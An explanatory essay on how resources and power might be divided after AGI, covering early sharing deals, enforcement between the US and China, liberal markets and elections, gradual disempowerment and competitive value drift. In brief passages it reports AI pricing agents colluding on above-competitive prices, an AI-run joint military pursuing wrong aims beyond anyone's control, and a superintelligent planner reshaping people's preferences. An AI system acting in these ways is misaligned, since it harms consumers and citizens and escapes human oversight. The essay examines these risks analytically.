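Two people can gain from an early deal even if neither expects to overtake the other. Suppose Beth and Bill will each have 100 units if governments open space to private owners and 10 if they don't, and both outcomes are equally likely. Bill values every unit equally, while Beth has logarithmic utility, so she values her prospects as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units. She agrees to pay Bill 30 units if space opens, and he agrees to pay her 8 if it doesn't. Beth will then have 70 or 18, which she values as much as a guaranteed 35.5. Bill will have 130 or 2, which raises his average from 55 to 66.

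In effect, Bill sells Beth insurance. People who want as many galaxies as possible for moral reasons could do the same. They would own more of space on average, but might end up with very little.

Whether such contracts would hold depends on how governments distribute the resources. If governments auction the resources, Beth and Bill can deposit money with a third party now. If governments give every citizen a free claim to some stars, Beth and Bill would have to pledge claims they don't yet own. Forethought notes that common-law courts generally won't enforce the transfer of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

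People can make a similar bet on moral questions. Suppose Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources, and there is a 10% chance that the total view in population ethics is correct. Ava thinks each unit would do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values resources equally either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the total view turns out to be right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4.

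Ava can't do much better than this with Ben alone, because he has only 50 units to sell. In a large market, she could bet everything she owns on the total view. At fair odds, a bet on something with a 10% chance pays ten times the stake, so her expected impact could rise at most about tenfold, however important she thinks the outcome is.

Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben let a future AI model decide who has won. They would choose a model from a developer they both trust, agree on the wording of the question and the date for asking it, and require the model to pass fairness tests first. If the model reached no conclusion, the bet would be void. According to the essay, such bets would move resources towards people who act on the correct moral view, whatever it is. That would happen only if the model got the answer right. If there is no right answer, or if the model repeats the outlook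 it learned in training, the bet rewards whoever guessed the model's outlook.

### Veils of ignorance

Early agreements resemble a thought experiment used by the economist John Harsanyi and later by Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they will occupy. Harsanyi argued in 1955 that they would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities, while Rawls argued in 1971 that they would choose whatever was best for the worst-off people.

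In the two-group example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 members would give A everything if they followed Harsanyi, for an expected utility of 0.7. If they followed Rawls, they would give A 38%, the same share as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because that split leaves both groups equally well off.

In a real early deal, A and B know who they are and what they want, and are unsure only about who will win. If each has an even chance of taking everything, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Both gain from any split that gives A between 25% and 50%, and Nash's rule gives A about 37%. This is close to Rawls's answer only by coincidence. If B had a 90% chance of winning, A's share under Nash's rule would fall to about 5%, while Harsanyi's and Rawls's answers would stay the same.

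Forethought accepts that the real veil is only partial. It claims that the more evenly matched the parties are, the more their agreements will tend to increase total welfare. The two-group example gives this claim little support. Even with equal odds, A gets 37%, which doesn't maximise total welfare whether we count groups or members.

The forum post *the singularity is a veil of ignorance* argues that the more radical the changes people expect from AI, the more their position resembles the one Rawls imagined, and that they should therefore organise society as if they might turn out to be anyone in it. But the people negotiating an early deal know they won't become chickens, and probably don't expect to become digital minds that somebody else owns, so uncertainty about who will win gives them no selfish reason to protect either group.

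### How the date changes the bargain

An early deal reflects what people want when they sign it. Someone who can't imagine using more than a comfortable house and an income might sell a claim to a galaxy cheaply. Once rich, they might discover projects that could use any number of galaxies.

Suppose A and B again have equal chances of taking everything, but A's members will later come to value every unit of resources equally, so that A's utility changes from √*t* to *t*. If the groups negotiate before this change, Nash's rule gives A 37% of the resources. If they negotiate after it, but before anyone knows who will win, an even split is the only one that neither would refuse. A therefore loses 13% of all resources by negotiating early, as judged by its later values.

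If A foresaw the change and cared about its future wants, it would insist on half from the start. Agreeing early therefore hurts A only if A misjudges what it will want later or doesn't care. B gains from A's mistake, so it has a reason to push for an early agreement.

### Holding a rival to its promise

Private parties can go to court to enforce an agreement, but no court can force a great power to share. Sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter a country that is about to gain control of everything.

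The logarithmic example gives some idea of how strong enforcement would have to be. Suppose a power that breaks an even split either wins all 10,000 units or ends up with 1. It should keep the agreement unless its chance of success is above about 92%, so its rival needs only about an 8% chance of stopping it. If the power's wants grew after the deal, it would be more likely to regret the deal, and the deal would also be harder to enforce. If it came to value every unit equally, for example, breaking the agreement would be worthwhile once its chance of success passed about 50%.

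Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and punish small violations before either can win outright. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections to detect violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. An AI agreement could likewise leave each power able to disable the other's systems. Such agreements work only if each power can see what the other is building, but the decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret.

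AI could also make promises more binding. A country could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, with orders to respond proportionately to small violations. It could even let them damage its own assets if it broke the agreement. Its rival would have to inspect those systems closely enough to be sure they would act as promised, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

The two powers could instead build a joint military under AI control, strong enough to enforce the deal against either. Historically, everyone would have tried to capture such a force, though Forethought thinks joint design might make it resistant to tampering. But a force that can overpower both of the strongest countries comes close to the dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe in their argument about lock-in, and nobody could stop it if its AI had the wrong aims.

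A reply to the essay, in *should we make grand deals about post agi outcomes*, proposes that the US and China jointly build one "consensus" superintelligence aligned to the good. The two countries would then have no rival systems to monitor, but they would have to agree on what "the good" means or on a way for the AI to find out. A sharing agreement would not require this.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. It suspects that political leaders may find the most promising mechanisms too strange to trust.

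### Deciding too soon

The main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough, and some would later see that they had reasoned badly. Most societies don't let children take on debt for this reason. Regret alone would not justify forbidding a deal, since every bet has a loser who regrets the result. After AGI, people may also be unable to recover from a bad deal by working, because their labour may be worth very little.

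Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s, which the critic of *AI 2040* also cites, went wrong partly because hyperinflation had left most people short of money and few understood shares. People sold their vouchers voluntarily, so consent alone is a weak safeguard when one side is desperate and the other understands the market.

Forethought would therefore consider letting people make early deals only if they passed a test of understanding. Ideally, the test would measure good judgement as well as knowledge, but people disagree about how to measure judgement, and whoever set the test could use it to exclude others.

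Voiding rules would let an arbiter cancel a deal. Courts already cancel contracts that people signed under duress or by mistake. Broader rules could cover deals that were foolish given what the parties could have known, but every loser would then have a reason to claim that their deal qualified. Such rules would also do little to help a country whose rival had already won.

An expiry date limits the damage from a mistake. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. But an expiry date can remove the benefit of agreeing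 early. If the US had a 99% chance of winning by the time an even split expired, China could hope for at most 9% in the next split. Knowing this, both sides might race to be ahead on that date.

A cap looks more promising. Forethought suggests that no individual should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their future resources. A similar limit would preserve much of the benefit in the great-power example. Suppose the US and China promise only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of its 10,000 units. The winner keeps 9,000 and the loser has 1,001, so at even odds the race is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units, instead of 100. Even a promise of 1% would raise that value to 1,000. The winner would have less to gain by breaking such a promise than by breaking an even split, but it would still decide alone how to use the remaining 90% or more.

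### What the United States and China are discussing

As of late November 2026, no public account of the US–China talks on AI mentions sharing future power or resources. The talks concern safety and communication.

During President Trump's visit to China in May, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their September statements announcing talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

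Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent later said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

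Experience with testing and incident reports could help the two countries build the monitoring that a sharing agreement would need. But they are still competing hard. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US tightened its controls on AI chips in the week of the summit. It also quotes an analyst who thinks Trump is less able to keep his promises now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

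Trump seems to expect a single winner, as in Forethought's example. He said the US was ahead and "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). By Forethought's numbers, even a country with an 80% chance of winning should accept an even split, but in that example both sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both.

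## Markets and elected governments without a special procedure

Even if the great powers never agree to share, people will probably go on trading and voting. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that the best way to manage the far future is through free markets, with elected governments to correct market failures. They imagine a civilisation of humans and AI on countless planets that allocates resources by trade. Many planets govern themselves, and federations impose fewer rules the more planets they cover. People's purchases, votes and arguments keep changing the civilisation's values, and nobody chooses them once and for all.

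Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw falling wages and concentrated capital in early industrial economies and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Nobody could have planned the details. A nineteenth-century coal miner, for example, couldn't have imagined working as an ultrasound technician. But industrial economies still needed workers, which may not be true of economies run by AI.

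### What markets can do without a planner

Prices combine knowledge that no single person has. If frost destroys a coffee crop, the price rises and people who have never heard of the frost drink less coffee. A superintelligent planner could process far more data than Soviet officials, but it would still have to get that data from people, who may not know, for example, how much they would give up for a larger house until they see the price. Goldstein and Salib mention the economist Friedrich Hayek's stronger view that such information doesn't exist until people choose.

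AI might still learn to predict those choices. Goldstein and Salib reply that even a planner who knew everything could do little better than a well-functioning market. Economists have proved that under ideal competition, trade continues until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Governments can choose among such outcomes by redistributing wealth and letting people trade again. Markets also reward firms that invent things, so they increase total wealth as well as dividing it.

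Goldstein and Salib expect several market failures to shrink. If AI makes contracts cheap to write and enforce, people living near a polluting factory could bargain with its owner directly. People who expect to live for millennia would also have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Monopoly may be harder to prevent. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which AI pricing agents in markets with few sellers settled on prices above the competitive level by themselves.

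Goldstein and Salib also deny that the first owners of space resources would necessarily determine their final use. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners can sell to people who value a resource more, and owners who refuse to sell encourage others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

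Trade in resources works best when owners mainly want money. An owner who wants to fill a galaxy with blissful minds has little reason to sell it to someone with other plans, and there may be no substitute for matter and energy. Goldstein and Salib answer that even groups who value every unit of resources equally can gain by specialising. One civilisation could work on propulsion while another worked on turning matter into computers. Faster ships would reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range.

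Suppose this kind of trade lets everyone achieve 20% more with what they own. A group with half of all resources achieves 0.6 instead of 0.5 on its own scale, and a group with 1% achieves 0.012 instead of 0.01. Both gain, but the small group still has only 1% of the resources, so even with innovation, the initial division matters when owners have incompatible aims.

### What elections can do

Elections let people remove bad rulers without violence. Losers accept the result because they may win next time, and the next government can reverse failed policies. Goldstein and Salib think this matters more as the future becomes harder to predict, because societies will make more unforeseeable mistakes. They also worry that long-lived dictators could keep bad policies in place for much longer. But they think the case for elections as a way to pool voters' knowledge will weaken, since AI may make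 individual predictions very accurate.

Elections also affect what leaders spend money on. Suppose a country has a million people, and its government can either hand out a million dollars or build something worth $5 to every resident. A dictator who needs only 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1,000 in cash. An elected leader who needs 500,001 votes can give each supporter only about $2, so building is the better way to win.

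AI voters could undermine this incentive. If a loyal AI voter cost $1 to make, the leader could spend the million dollars on a million votes and ignore everybody else. This is another reason for the constitutional limits on copied voters that Goldstein and Salib favour.

The right to vote also makes promises of redistribution more credible. Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the poor threaten to revolt and the rich offer to share their wealth. The poor doubt the offer because the rich could withdraw it once the threat has passed. If the rich instead give the poor the vote, the poor can keep voting for redistribution, and the rich would find it hard to take the vote away.

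AI soldiers and surveillance might make revolt impossible, leaving elites with no reason to make the offer. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology may also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AI agents with their own aims may demand a share. But more powerful weapons would protect citizens only by increasing the danger of catastrophe, and the AI agents' demands might protect only the agents themselves.

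Finally, elected institutions help people with conflicting values compromise. Parties form coalitions, legislatures negotiate, and rights protect minorities. In the two-group example, B's protection would have to come mostly from rights, because A has enough votes to win every election. A constitutional right to equal shares would give B 0.3, but B would again get nothing if A could repeal that right by simple majority.

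### Whether good outcomes require better values

Goldstein and Salib don't think liberalism's success depends on moral progress. Markets can satisfy people's preferences even when everyone is selfish, so a society whose values had stopped improving could still become much better off. They compare liberalism with other feasible institutions, so they would still choose it if it achieved only 10% of the best physically possible value, as long as nothing else would do better.

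The case for markets depends on equating welfare with getting what one wants. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that permanent values would be more worrying if welfare consisted of pleasure, friendship or other particular goods. A market could then give people what they want and still produce very little of value.

Markets also give more weight to the preferences of people with more money. Suppose a billionaire would pay $1 million to turn a moon into a monument, while 1,000 poor families would pay $100 each to live there. The billionaire would outbid the families by $1 million to $100,000, although they may need the moon far more. Goldstein and Salib would correct such inequalities through taxes and transfers. But voters would have to support this, and chickens and digital minds that somebody owns would have neither money nor votes.

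Goldstein and Salib hope that liberal societies will make moral progress because people have to defend their values in public. MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral truths that might require sacrifices. Goldstein and Salib respond that isolation has drawbacks. A hermit who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die without passing them on, and a preacher who wants converts risks hearing a better argument. But AI could make isolation easier by working and trading on a community's behalf while its members heard only from each other.

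### When states no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a coup or an AI revolt. Institutions have served people partly because they depended on human work and participation. As AI replaces people, that dependence weakens in the economy, culture and government. Changes in one area also affect the others. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

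In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, applies this to the history of democracy. He argues that democracy spread because states competed, and those that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. If AI does the work and the fighting, states lose that reason to share power.

Goldstein and Salib expect voters to respond by taxing AI. Suppose AI earns 99% of all income and human workers earn 1%. If people who own no AI earned all the wages and also received the revenue from a 40% tax on AI income, they would have about 41% of total income. Companies would still have good reason to produce what people wanted.

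Drawing on research about oil states, Kulveit and colleagues also worry that a state funded by taxes on AI would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib object that the research concerns states that earn most of their income from abroad and need few people to collect it. A state that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Redistribution would also let more people buy AI, so the state would depend on more owners. Norway's government still answers to its voters despite large oil revenues.

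But a government can seize a data centre more easily than it can seize a worker's skills. Goldstein and Salib themselves point out that democratic voters could easily expropriate a company that owned all the AI. A government with a loyal AI army could do the same without asking voters, and would then no longer need the owners' cooperation. A country that sold AI services worldwide and employed few people would also look much more like an oil state than Norway does.

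In a conversation with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib discuss the related danger that loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need human supporters. Their argument that taxation can solve mass poverty assumes that elections still decide who governs, but Duvenaud's argument gives a reason why rulers might stop holding real elections.

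Human labour may also keep some value. Suppose an AI system could do a person's daily work in an hour, but could earn $1,000 in that hour doing something else. Its owner would gain by paying the person anything below $1,000 a day. But if an extra hour of AI cost only $2, the person could earn no more than $2 a day. Wages could also fall too low to live on if AI and people competed for the same scarce land or energy.

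*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead lead voters to restrict AI. They would have to act before companies and governments could ignore them, and a country that imposed restrictions might fall behind one that didn't.

### Values that spread because they win

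Competition could change a civilisation's values even if everybody kept their property and their vote. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" value systems whose only aim is to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. People who value beauty or want to prevent suffering spend resources on those aims, so they may grow more slowly. This problem could remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

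Suppose locusts start with 1% of all resources and grow by 3% a year, while everyone else grows by 2%. After 1,000 years, the locusts own more than 99%, without attacking or persuading anyone. Their advantage stops increasing once all resources are claimed, as long as owners can defend what they have. One commenter on the talk guesses that unrestrained locusts would destroy only about 20% of the future's expected value, but thinks serious safeguards would be necessary if attackers in space could overcome defenders.

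Competition can also produce things that people value. Beren Millidge argues in his December 2025 keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop that human values evolved through harsh competition for survival. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* doubts that the same process would favour friendship, play or democracy after AGI. Digital minds can copy themselves or merge, so they may not need the habits that helped humans cooperate.

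People could also control what competition rewards. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. Buyers and regulators could likewise favour AI systems that obey and don't harm others. The paper acknowledges that AI reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Regulation that favours safe systems also requires a government that responds to its citizens, so gradual disempowerment would weaken that regulation.

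In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson accepts that competition will keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary. Someone who wants particular values to survive has more reason to worry, because markets and elections may let those values disappear even if nobody would have voted to abandon them.

### Why not give the decision to one system

A single superintelligence could suppress this competition and direct resources towards chosen aims. Trivedi and colleagues argue that it would also override the procedures open societies use to settle disagreements. In a court or legislature, the people affected can provide information, challenge the decision and demand reasons. An AI that imposes the result it calculates is best takes away those opportunities, even if its prediction is correct.

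Any objective the AI pursued would favour some values over others, and so settle disputes that democracies deliberately leave open. People's preferences might then change in response to the AI, so it could appear to satisfy those preferences by making them easier to satisfy. For Trivedi and colleagues, a solution must be legitimate to be acceptable, however efficient it is.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that competition automatically leads to cooperation, so their argument gives more support to Goldstein and Salib's courts and elections than to the markets. Cooperation is more likely when the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognise and punish cheats, and have time to respond before the damage spreads. AI systems that hide behind intermediaries or change quickly may not meet those conditions. Governments would have to enforce the conditions, for instance by making owners identify their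 AI agents.

### Surviving AGI with decisions still open

Goldstein and Salib's proposal requires liberal institutions to survive the arrival of AGI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved to work at human speeds and may not work for AI. If technology advanced ten times as fast as today, a four-year term would contain forty years of change at today's pace. A court that took two years to hear a case might rule after the government had already replaced its officials with loyal AI. Courts and legislatures could use AI to work faster, but they would need AI systems that the government didn't control.

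Elections can correct mistakes only if early decisions can be reversed. Voters can repeal a bad tax, but they may be unable to recall settlers sent to another galaxy. Giving votes to billions of AI systems would also be hard to reverse, because the new voters could block any attempt to remove them. A market sale can also be irreversible if the buyer uses the purchased resources to build weapons nobody can overcome.

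Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes to deal with AI. A constitutional limit on AI votes would itself be a lasting decision about who counts. Elected governments could keep other choices open by delaying some launches and sales. This would impose part of the long reflection that Goldstein and Salib criticise, though citizens could vote to end it.
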